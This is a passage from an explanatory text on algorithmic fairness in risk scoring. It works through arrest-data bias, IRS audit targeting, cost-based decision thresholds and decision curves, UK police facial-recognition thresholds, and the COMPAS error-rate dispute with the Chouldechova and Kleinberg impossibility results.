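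Black offenders were less likely than White offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault, the opposite of what many people would expect, and much of this gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Black and White offenders had similar arrest rates within each city, but about half of all the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender happened in Memphis. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that communities with less trust in the police may cooperate less.

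Ample evidence shows that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which the police mostly find by looking for them. One study cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that the concentration of police in parts of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. A model that predicts any new arrest may therefore overestimate one group's risk for drug offences and underestimate it for assault, and the two errors may partly cancel out without anyone being able to tell.

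Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a gap between the recorded outcome and the true one also affects which inputs a model should use. If two people have the same arrest record and the area they live in has little effect on behaviour, the one in the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. But a model trained on arrests will give that person a higher score, because another arrest is more likely. They recommend leaving out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is positively related to the recorded outcome and negatively related to the true one, or the reverse. This rule is mathematically guaranteed to work for models in which the input has a linear effect, and their simulations suggest that it works more widely.

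### Selective labels: tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) learns how much a person underpaid only by auditing them. Its ordinary audits target people it already suspects, so those records can't show how much everyone else underpaid. Amsterdam's welfare model, discussed later, has a similar limitation because its labels come from past investigations. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line, and researchers used nearly 72,000 of these audits to test different ways of choosing whom to investigate.

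Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the difference arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS's main audit programme for these claimants targets people who claim too much. The researchers simulated other rules for choosing whom to audit, while keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%.

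| How the rule ranks claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap. The claimants who underpay most have substantial business income but hide enough of it to appear eligible for the credit, and most of them are not Black. Black claimants more often make mistakes about which children they may claim. The researchers suggest this is partly because the rules fit some families badly.

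The choice of target doesn't explain the whole gap. Even when the target is overclaimed credits, the predicted ranking produces a wider gap than the true one (1.75 percentage points against 1.08), so prediction errors also contribute. One possible source of these errors is that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

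*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect for income. The researchers trained one model to predict whether a taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200 and another to predict the amount, then used each to select the same number of people to audit. The first model selected no one from the top fifth of earners, and its audits found $3.05 billion in underpaid tax. The second concentrated on high earners, and its audits found $10.22 billion. However, 23.3% of the second model's audits found no significant underpayment, compared with 3.5% of the first's, so it burdened many more honest taxpayers.

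Audits selected by predicted amount also cost about six times as much. With a fixed budget of $125 million, they found $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for audits selected by predicted probability. Elzayn and colleagues report a similar problem. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for any other claimant. They still found that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost.

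### Tests that a reviewer can run

**A second measure of the outcome.** The reviewer sorts people by score, as for a reliability diagram, and compares groups with equal scores on a different measure of the same thing. This is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with spending. The test can reveal a difference that the record misses, but the second measure may have its own bias. A hospital can diagnose only the people who come in, so a count of diagnoses may also understate illness among those with less access to care. For violent crime, the second measure is often a survey of victims. The racial mix of offenders that victims describe roughly matches the mix in arrest data, but a match in the totals doesn't prove that each offence is equally likely to lead to an arrest. Surveys usually can't provide this check for drug dealing, because there is usually no victim to ask.

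**Random checks.** Investigators can thoroughly examine a random sample of people, including people the model didn't flag. In the fraud example, checking 500 people in each group would find about 100 fraudsters in each, or 20%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. Since the recorded rates are 10% in C and 16% in D, the detection rate would be between 43% and 61% in C and between 68% and 97% in D, enough to show that the two differ. If only 1% of people committed fraud, 500 checks per group would find about five cases in each, too few to estimate the detection rates well. Random checks also burden people whom nobody suspects, and they miss whatever investigators can't detect, as even the IRS's random audits miss some tax evasion by the rich.

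**A different outcome.** The reviewer retrains the model to predict another plausible outcome and compares who is flagged. This takes little work if the data already exist, and the health and tax cases show how much it can reveal. It can't establish which outcome is the right one to predict. If the flags hardly change, the choice between those two outcomes matters little, but both could share a flaw, as two kinds of arrest record would.

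### When nobody knows the size of the bias

A reviewer who knew the detection rates in the fraud example could divide each group's scores by them and recover the true risks, but usually nobody knows them. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate, and records alone can't separate the two. Recorded rates of 10% and 16% could also arise if investigators caught 80% of the fraud in both groups and the true rates were 12.5% and 20%. Then adjusting the scores for unequal detection would make C look riskier than it is.

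The size of recording bias is hard to check, which is a serious objection to adjusting for it, particularly in criminal justice. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that rearrest data exaggerate racial disparities, so a fairness constraint that seems to reduce accuracy may not make predictions of actual crime any worse. They may be right, but they also note that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, so nobody can check how large a correction should be. Even the direction of the correction is uncertain in the data of Fogliato and colleagues. When they controlled for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed size and sometimes sign depending on which incidents they included. They concluded that these data alone can't correct the bias.

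Using the records unadjusted also relies on a guess, that detection is equal. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest testing a range of plausible assumptions instead. When they did this with 25,918 felony arrests, whether a model should use neighbourhood depended on how they assumed neighbourhood was related to offending.

In the fraud example, a reviewer might be confident that investigators catch 80% of the fraud in D, but think the rate in C could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The corrected score for higher-risk people is then 35% in D and between 22% and 44% in C. At a threshold of 20%, the model flags higher-risk people in both C and D wherever the true rate in C falls in that range, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. At a threshold of 30%, it flags those in C only if investigators catch less than about 58% of the fraud there, so the agency would have good reason to pay for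 random checks before using the model.

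## Setting the cost of each error and the threshold that follows

A model can have accurate scores for the right outcome and still flag too many or too few people. The right number depends on how bad it is to flag someone wrongly compared with missing someone who should be flagged. Once a decision-maker has settled that comparison, simple arithmetic gives the threshold.

### From costs to a threshold

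Let C_FP stand for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, both in the same unit. The unit can be money, but it can also be "one false alarm". Take a person whose score, p, is accurate. If the model flags this person, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the model doesn't flag them, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

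(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

flag when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the costs of the two errors. If one false negative is as bad as r false positives, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + r). Equal costs give 0.5, and a ratio of 9 gives 0.1, the threshold in the ADNEX data on ovarian tumours. Doctors who follow that threshold treat one missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessarily extensive operations. If a false positive is worse than a false negative, the threshold rises above 0.5. The base rate doesn't appear in the rule because an accurate score already reflects it.

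Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, measure the cost of each error as the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for the same person. The cost of missing a cancer is how much worse the patient does than if doctors had found it. If no treatment would help, that cost may be small even though the cancer is deadly.

In the two-group example, suppose the outcome is an illness and missing a case is three times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. The unit of cost in the table is one false alarm.

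| Score | People | Expected cost of flagging one person | Expected cost of not flagging them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 700 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Flagging has the lower expected cost for the 1,100 people who score 0.4 or 0.8, although only 690 people in total are ill. Flagging them produces 500 false positives and misses 90 ill people, for a total cost of 500 + 3 × 90 = 770. A threshold of 0.5 would flag 400 people, with 80 false positives and 370 misses, for a total cost of 80 + 3 × 370 = 1,190.

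These are the same 1,100 people whom the model flagged after rebalancing. Flagging them was a mistake under equal costs but is now the best available choice. Only the stated costs have changed, so a reviewer who sees 1,100 flags for 690 positives can't tell whether something is wrong without knowing the cost ratio. Rebalancing to a 50:50 mix and keeping a threshold of 0.5 effectively sets this ratio to the number of negatives per positive (1.9 here), usually unintentionally.

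### When the rule holds

The derivation assumes that scores are accurate, but Flores and colleagues point out that they only have to be accurate around the threshold. If the model gave 0.95 instead of 0.8, and 0.02 instead of 0.1, its ECE would be worse but it would still flag the right 1,100 people. An error close to the threshold does more damage. If a score of 0.4 really meant a risk of 20% in group B, the expected cost per person would be 0.8 for flagging those 300 people and 0.6 for leaving them alone, so flagging them would be a mistake.

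Accuracy at a single point isn't enough when the base rate can change. Suppose the model moves to a region where 15% of people have the illness instead of 34.5%. After the odds correction, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a real risk of about 18%, below the threshold, and a score of 0.8 to about 57%. A clinic that kept using the old scores would flag everyone at 0.4, and each of those flags would leave it worse off. Flores and colleagues therefore want scores to be accurate across the whole range users could plausibly need.

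The rule also assumes that an error is equally harmful whoever it affects, which is often untrue. Extensive surgery for a benign ovarian tumour can end a younger woman's chance of having children, so she might reasonably want a higher threshold than a woman past menopause. This is easy to arrange if the scores are accurate, because each patient can compare her risk with her own threshold.

Costs to an agency can vary just as much. An IRS audit costs $370 for a low-paid claimant with substantial business income and $23 for other claimants. If an audit recovers $2,000 whenever it finds an underpayment, then, counting only the government's money, it pays for itself when the chance of finding one is above 18.5% for the first group and 1.2% for the second. A single threshold would waste money on one group or miss underpayments in the other.

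Finally, there must be enough capacity to act on every flag. If the clinic in the example had only 600 places, it should fill them with the 400 people who scored 0.8 and 200 of those who scored 0.4. The total cost would be 1,070 instead of 770. A clinic with a cost ratio of 8 would take the same 600 people as one with a ratio of 3, because both would start with the highest scores. The ratio is still useful for working out the value of more places. At a ratio of 3, each extra place for someone with a score of 0.4 lowers the expected cost by 0.6, so 500 more places would lower it by 300.

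### Where the cost ratio comes from

Data on past outcomes can't establish how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The most direct method is to ask the people responsible for the decision. Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has built forecasting tools for probation and parole agencies, asks officials how they weigh the two errors and then trains the model to match their answer. In his field, a miss, or false negative, is someone the model rates as safe who then commits a serious crime. A false alarm, or false positive, is someone who would have stayed out of trouble but gets stricter supervision or stays in prison. Stricter supervision and more time in prison are very different consequences, so a ratio that officials chose for supervision decisions shouldn't carry over to decisions about release.

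Most people find it hard to say how many times worse one error is than another, and their answer can depend on the wording of the question. One check is to ask it in two forms. An official who says that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should be willing to act at a risk of about 9%. If the same official would act only at 30%, that implies a miss is about 2.3 times as bad, so at least one of the answers is wrong.

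Choosing between concrete results can be easier. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 finds 280 more ill people and causes 420 more false alarms. Anyone who thinks this is worthwhile considers a miss at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The question has to be about these changes, not the totals. At a threshold of 0.25 there are 500 false positives and 90 false negatives, and a reader could easily mistake their ratio, 5.6 to 1, for the cost ratio, which is 3.

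Often the ratio doesn't need to be exact. The table shows the total cost of four policies at several ratios.

| Policy | False positives | Misses | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 3 | Cost at ratio 8 | Cost at ratio 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 690 | 690 | 2,070 | 5,520 | 8,280 |
| Flag scores of 0.8 | 80 | 370 | 450 | 1,190 | 3,040 | 4,520 |
| Flag scores of 0.4 and 0.8 | 500 | 90 | 590 | 770 | 1,220 | 1,580 |
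| Flag everyone | 1,310 | 0 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 1,310 |

Flagging the 1,100 people gives the lowest weighted total of errors at every ratio between 1.5 and 9. Two officials who disagree about whether a miss is twice or eight times as bad as a false alarm can therefore agree on whom to flag. Real scores have many more than three values, so the list of flagged people would change gradually as the ratio changed. We could still compare the lists at the two officials' ratios to count how many people the disagreement affects.

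### Decision curves

Medical researchers have a standard way of testing a range of ratios, called decision-curve analysis. It uses a quantity called net benefit, which adds up the true positives and subtracts the false positives at the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

net benefit at threshold t = (true positives ÷ all cases) − (false positives ÷ all cases) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.25, t ÷ (1 − t) is one third, so three false positives cancel out one true positive. The researcher calculates the net benefit at every threshold that a reasonable doctor might use, and compares the model with two policies that need no model, flagging everyone and flagging nobody. For the two-group example, the results are:

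| Threshold | Cost ratio | Model | Flag everyone | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.217 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.120 | −0.310 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.067 | −1.183 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.217 is equivalent to finding 217 ill people in every 1,000 with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.05 suits someone who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At that threshold the model adds nothing, however accurate its scores are, because its lowest score is above 0.05 and it flags everyone.

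By the same calculation, ADNEX looks less impressive than its 4.6% FNR might suggest. At the 10% threshold its net benefit is 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman the extensive operation. Nearly half of these women had cancer, so operating extensively on all of them is a fairly good policy if missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessarily extensive operation. The difference is still a large gain for the women who benefit, equivalent to sparing about 130 in every 1,000 an unnecessarily extensive operation without missing any more cancers.

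Flores and colleagues use a version of net benefit that rewards true negatives instead of penalising false positives. At a given threshold, the two versions differ by the same amount for every model, so they rank models in the same order.

### Averaging over plausible costs

Decision curves can cross, with one model better at low thresholds and another at high ones. Flores and colleagues note that decision-curve analysts have avoided reducing the whole curve to a single number, so they have no mathematical way to choose between such models. Common single-number metrics such as accuracy and AUC don't help much. Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad. AUC measures how well the model would do if its scores were perfectly calibrated, so it's the same for the accurate and rebalanced scores in the example, even though the rebalanced scores lead to more errors at a threshold of 0.5.

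Their alternative is to average the cost of errors over the thresholds that people might actually use. The Brier score is already an average of this kind. At each threshold t, let a false positive cost t and a false negative cost 1 − t, the ratio that makes t the right threshold. Averaging these costs equally over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the Brier score. Flores and colleagues build on a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which shows that every proper scoring rule (a measure on which a forecaster does best by giving honest probabilities) is an average of costs over thresholds. These rules differ only in how they weight the thresholds.

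The Brier score gives a threshold of 95% as much weight as one of 5%, but no doctor would wait for a 95% chance of cancer before acting. Flores and colleagues average only over thresholds between a lower and an upper bound, and over the base rates that a hospital might plausibly have. The result is an adjusted form of the log score, which penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Poor calibration then has little effect on the score unless it could change a decision.

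This is a sensible way to choose between models, but it doesn't choose the threshold. Setting the bounds also takes a judgement about costs, though people may find it easier to agree on a range than on a single number. And if some people believe the ratio is 2 and others believe it is 20, a model that does well on average may suit neither group.

### Who should choose

In medicine, both errors usually fall on the same person. A woman with an ovarian tumour would be harmed by either a missed cancer or an unnecessary operation, so her doctor can ask her how she weighs one against the other. Elsewhere, the errors tend to fall on different people. In benefit fraud detection, a false positive harms an innocent claimant, while undetected fraud costs taxpayers money. Setting a cost ratio in such cases means deciding how much harm to one person is acceptable for the benefit of another, and the person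 harmed seldom makes that decision.

The institution that sets the threshold often notices one error far more than the other. If a parole board releases someone who then commits murder, it will read about it in the newspapers. It will probably never learn that a prisoner it kept inside would not have reoffended. A fraud office counts the money it recovers but may not count the hours honest claimants spent proving their claims. Both have reasons to set the threshold lower than a neutral person would, even if they act in good faith.

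Developers are also poorly placed to set the ratio. They rarely know what a flag leads to, and they can set it by accident, since leaving the threshold at 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. It would be better for someone accountable to the public to set the ratio after hearing from people affected by each kind of error, and to publish it with the reasons before anyone sees which threshold gives the most convenient results. This won't produce a uniquely correct number, but it gives critics something specific to dispute. A recent case from British policing shows what can happen without this process.

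### Police face searches in Britain

Police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office, often with pictures from security cameras or doorbells. A threshold sets how similar a custody photograph must be to the search picture to appear in the results. A trained operator then looks at the faces and passes any likely match to an investigating officer.

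The similarity score isn't a probability. A threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person, so police can't use the cost formula directly. They have to measure the error rates at each threshold and choose the combination they prefer. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) provides the measurements.

The test used pictures of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets, who had agreed to take part. The pictures included custody-style portraits, officers' phone photographs and selfies. The testers searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 images, most of them real custody photographs. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and missing from it in 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

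With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns faces when the person isn't in the database, and all of those faces are wrong. The table shows what happens as the threshold falls, for 2,000 imagined searches, half of them for people in the database.

| Threshold | Searches that find the right person (of 1,000) | Searches that return a false match (of 1,000) | Extra false matches per extra correct one |
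|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 65 |

The last column shows how many false matches each step down adds for every additional person found. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 is hard to argue against, since it finds 55 more people and adds two false matches. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 makes sense only if missing a suspect is at least 65 times as bad as returning a false match. If fewer than half of real searches concern someone in the database, each step adds more false matches per person found than the table shows.

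The trade-off doesn't affect everyone equally. The table gives the share of searches that returned a false match when the person was absent, and the share that returned the correct match when the person was present.

| | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False match, threshold 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| False match, threshold 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
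| False match, threshold 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| False match, threshold 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct match, threshold 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Correct match, threshold 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 90.1% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was also higher for women than for men overall, and for people under 42 than for older people. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but correct matches fell to 91.9% overall. They fell to 87% for Black subjects, compared with 91% for White and 98% for Asian subjects. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.85 looks like the best compromise, with nearly all the correct matches and very few false ones.

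The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match directly affects someone whose custody photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person police are looking for. Most of those wrongly listed belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. When searches were simulated using the mix of people British police arrest, Black women made up about 1% of the searches but 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70.

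These numbers are imprecise. The 401 people included 60 Black women, and the 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points. The 0.04% for White subjects has a standard error of 0.04 points, which is what one person with a false match would produce. The exact ratio between the groups is therefore unreliable, although a difference this large is very unlikely to be luck. The test photographs were also generally good, unlike many stills from security cameras. The real database is roughly a hundred times as large as the test one, which gives each search many more chances of hitting a lookalike. But the test database had equal numbers of each group, whereas the real one probably contains far fewer Black women, and so fewer faces that a search could confuse with theirs.

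Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

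Whether the forces had a good argument depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. If the test's figures applied to real searches, a 14% hit rate at a high threshold would mean that only about 15% of searches concerned someone in the database. Nearly three-quarters of the searches that returned a match at the lower threshold would then have returned only the wrong people, and the forces would have lost very little at the higher one. If real photographs are much worse than the test ones, many correct matches would score low, and the higher threshold would have made the police miss real suspects. The published figures don't show which is the case, but the council could have found out by following up a sample of the lost matches.

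The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds a match in over 99% of searches where the person is in the database. In the test, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. The Home Office also says the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with those results.

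Others who might have questioned the choice didn't know about it. A deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had heard of the bias only the week before. She called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

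The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought a replacement algorithm, which it planned to test in early 2026. It says the new software can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. That would help if police used those settings, but the old software had them too. It produced no false matches for any group at 0.90, and the differences between groups at 0.85 were not statistically significant. However, a test of this size can miss real differences. At 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people, and a larger test might have shown that this gap was real.

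The department's main defence is that trained people check every result, and that police treat a match as a lead and never as evidence. Under the threshold rule, this amounts to claiming that false positives do little harm. If an operator discards a wrong face within a minute, the error wastes only a minute's work, and a low threshold could be right. The National Physical Laboratory left these human checks out of its test, so the claim rested on training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look into how forces use the tool.

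The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026, a week after the government promised tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence. Some made too few other enquiries before acting on a match, and in a few cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found that officers had searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

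These findings undermine the assumption that a false match does almost no harm, which the case for a low threshold depends on. They don't show how often a false match harms someone. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned by mistake.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectors' figures of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. If the count covers the same searches as the earlier 56%, police are now getting possible matches more often than before they briefly raised the threshold. CaraComp also reports that police don't always record their searches, and without complete records nobody can work out how many of those matches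 were right.

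## Why error rates differ between groups even when the score is accurate

A model can score the right outcome accurately and use a threshold that reflects how bad each type of error is, yet still make one type of error much more often for one group than another. The best-known dispute over such a gap concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported counts from a test of the score on defendants in Broward County, Florida, which mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial.

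The journalists treated a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although arrests are an imperfect record of crime.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
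| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica focused on the FPR and the FNR. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the right comparison was the PPV, which was similar for both groups, so flagged defendants in each group were about equally likely to reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct, and all of them come from the same eight counts.

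According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset includes too many reoffenders, and correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The FPR and FNR barely change, because the FPR covers only non-reoffenders and the FNR only reoffenders. The PPV does fall, to about 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants if the correction removes the same share of reoffenders from both groups. A flag would then predict reoffending less reliably than either side thought, but the dispute would be the same.

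### How the base rate fixes the error rates

The two sides' figures can't vary independently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a group's base rate, PPV and FNR together determine its FPR. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It has N × p positives, and the model catches a share 1 − FNR of them:

true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

The PPV gives the number of false positives that come with each true positive, which is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. At a PPV of 80%, for example, there is one false positive for every four true ones. Multiplying the true positives by this ratio gives the false positives, and dividing those by the N × (1 − p) negatives gives the FPR:

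FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

In the two-group example, at a threshold of 0.5, the three factors for group A are 0.754, 0.25 and 0.558. Their product is 10.5%, the FPR we counted earlier. For group B, the factors are 0.351, 0.25 and 0.308, which gives an FPR of 2.7%.

The PPV is 80% in both groups. If the model also missed 44.2% of positives in both groups, group B's FPR would be 4.9%, still less than half of group A's, because the base rates differ. Chouldechova concludes that if two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they can't also have the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the model makes no false positives.

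The same formula splits the COMPAS gap into its parts.

| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: p ÷ (1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| False positives per true positive: (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged: 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| FPR (the product) | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 |

The difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrows the gap, and the larger share of Black reoffenders who were flagged widens it.

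Some critics said that the journalists had set the cut-off too low and should have counted only scores above 7 as high risk. Chouldechova found that the gaps in error rates persisted across the range of cut-offs, including that one. She also noted that a high cut-off is hard to reconcile with published estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and 15 or more times as much as a false alarm. Even at the lowest ratio, 2.6, the cost formula gives a cut-off of 28% risk.

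The gap still affects defendants even when it can be explained. If a flag added a year to every defendant's penalty, Black defendants who never reoffended would on average serve 2.6 months more than white defendants who never reoffended. This is the 21-point gap in false positive rates multiplied by 12 months. Among defendants who did reoffend, the difference would be 2.4 months.

### The impossibility theorem

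Chouldechova's result is about flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result about the scores themselves, with no threshold involved, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set out three conditions that a fair score might be expected to meet: it should be calibrated within each group, truly negative people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should truly positive people. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every outcome perfectly.

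The proof is short. If a score is calibrated within a group, the scores in that group add up to its number of positives. Let x be the average score of the group's negatives and y the average score of its positives. Dividing the total by the number of people gives

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to

x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p)

In group A, the average score is 0.300 for negatives (x) and 0.602 for positives (y), so x ÷ (1 − y) is 0.300 ÷ 0.398, or 0.754. Those are the odds for a base rate of 43%. In group B the averages are 0.192 and 0.454, and 0.192 ÷ 0.546 is 0.351, which matches a base rate of 26%. If both groups had the same x and the same y, this ratio would be the same for both, so their base rates would have to be equal. The only exception is a perfect model, where x is 0 and y is 1. The ratio is then zero divided by zero, which puts no limit on the base rate.

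When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. A model that gives everyone the base rate as their score will always meet them, but it can't tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

The theorem does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judgement. If the groups' base rates differ and a judge's estimates are calibrated for both groups but imperfect, the average estimate must differ between the groups among defendants who do not reoffend, among those who do, or among both.

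### How large the conflict is

The theorem doesn't say how badly a given score must fail. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply the missing quantity. Their equation holds for any score that is calibrated overall, even if it isn't calibrated within each group:

weighted error imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × (group A's share of the positives − group A's share of the negatives)

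Error imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' actual positive rates among people with the same score. Each difference is weighted by the share of people it concerns, multiplied by each group's proportion of those people, so it counts for more where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error of the scores is also called the Brier score.

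In the two-group example, the mean squared error is 0.1565. Group A has 430 of the 690 positives (62.3%) and 570 of the 1,310 negatives (43.5%), a gap of 0.188. The right-hand side is 0.1565 × 0.188, or 0.029. The scores are calibrated within both groups, so the miscalibration term is zero and error imbalance must account for the full 0.029.

| | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Difference | Weight | Difference × weight |
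|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 0.602 | 0.454 | 0.148 | 0.081 | 0.012 |
| Negatives | 0.300 | 0.192 | 0.108 | 0.161 | 0.017 |

The weight for positives is 0.345 × 0.623 × 0.377, where 0.345 is their share of all 2,000 people, and 0.623 and 0.377 are the proportions of them in group A and group B. The two products add up to 0.029.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. The gap in group make-up is set by the population, so a developer can shrink the budget only by making the model more accurate. Giving all 2,000 people a score of 0.345 would remove the error imbalance, because positives and negatives would then have the same average score in both groups. But the mean squared error would rise to 0.226, and the budget would rise by almost half, to 0.0425. The whole budget would then be miscalibration, because a score of 0.345 would mean a risk of 43%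 in group A and 26% in group B.

"Unfairness" is a slightly odd name for the total, because its two parts can favour opposite groups. When a flag is a burden, the error imbalance in the original scores disadvantages group A, whose members get higher scores than members of group B with the same outcome. The uniform score favours group A, because it is below its members' real risk. A developer who trades one part for the other changes which group is disadvantaged as well as the form of the disadvantage.

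The equation also has a version for flags. Applied to the COMPAS counts above, it gives a budget of 0.026. About 56% of this comes from the gaps in FPR and FNR. The other 44% comes from differences in how often Black and white defendants with the same label reoffended. Most of that 44% comes from the low-risk label, which Northpointe's argument about PPV leaves out. Among defendants with a low score, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended.

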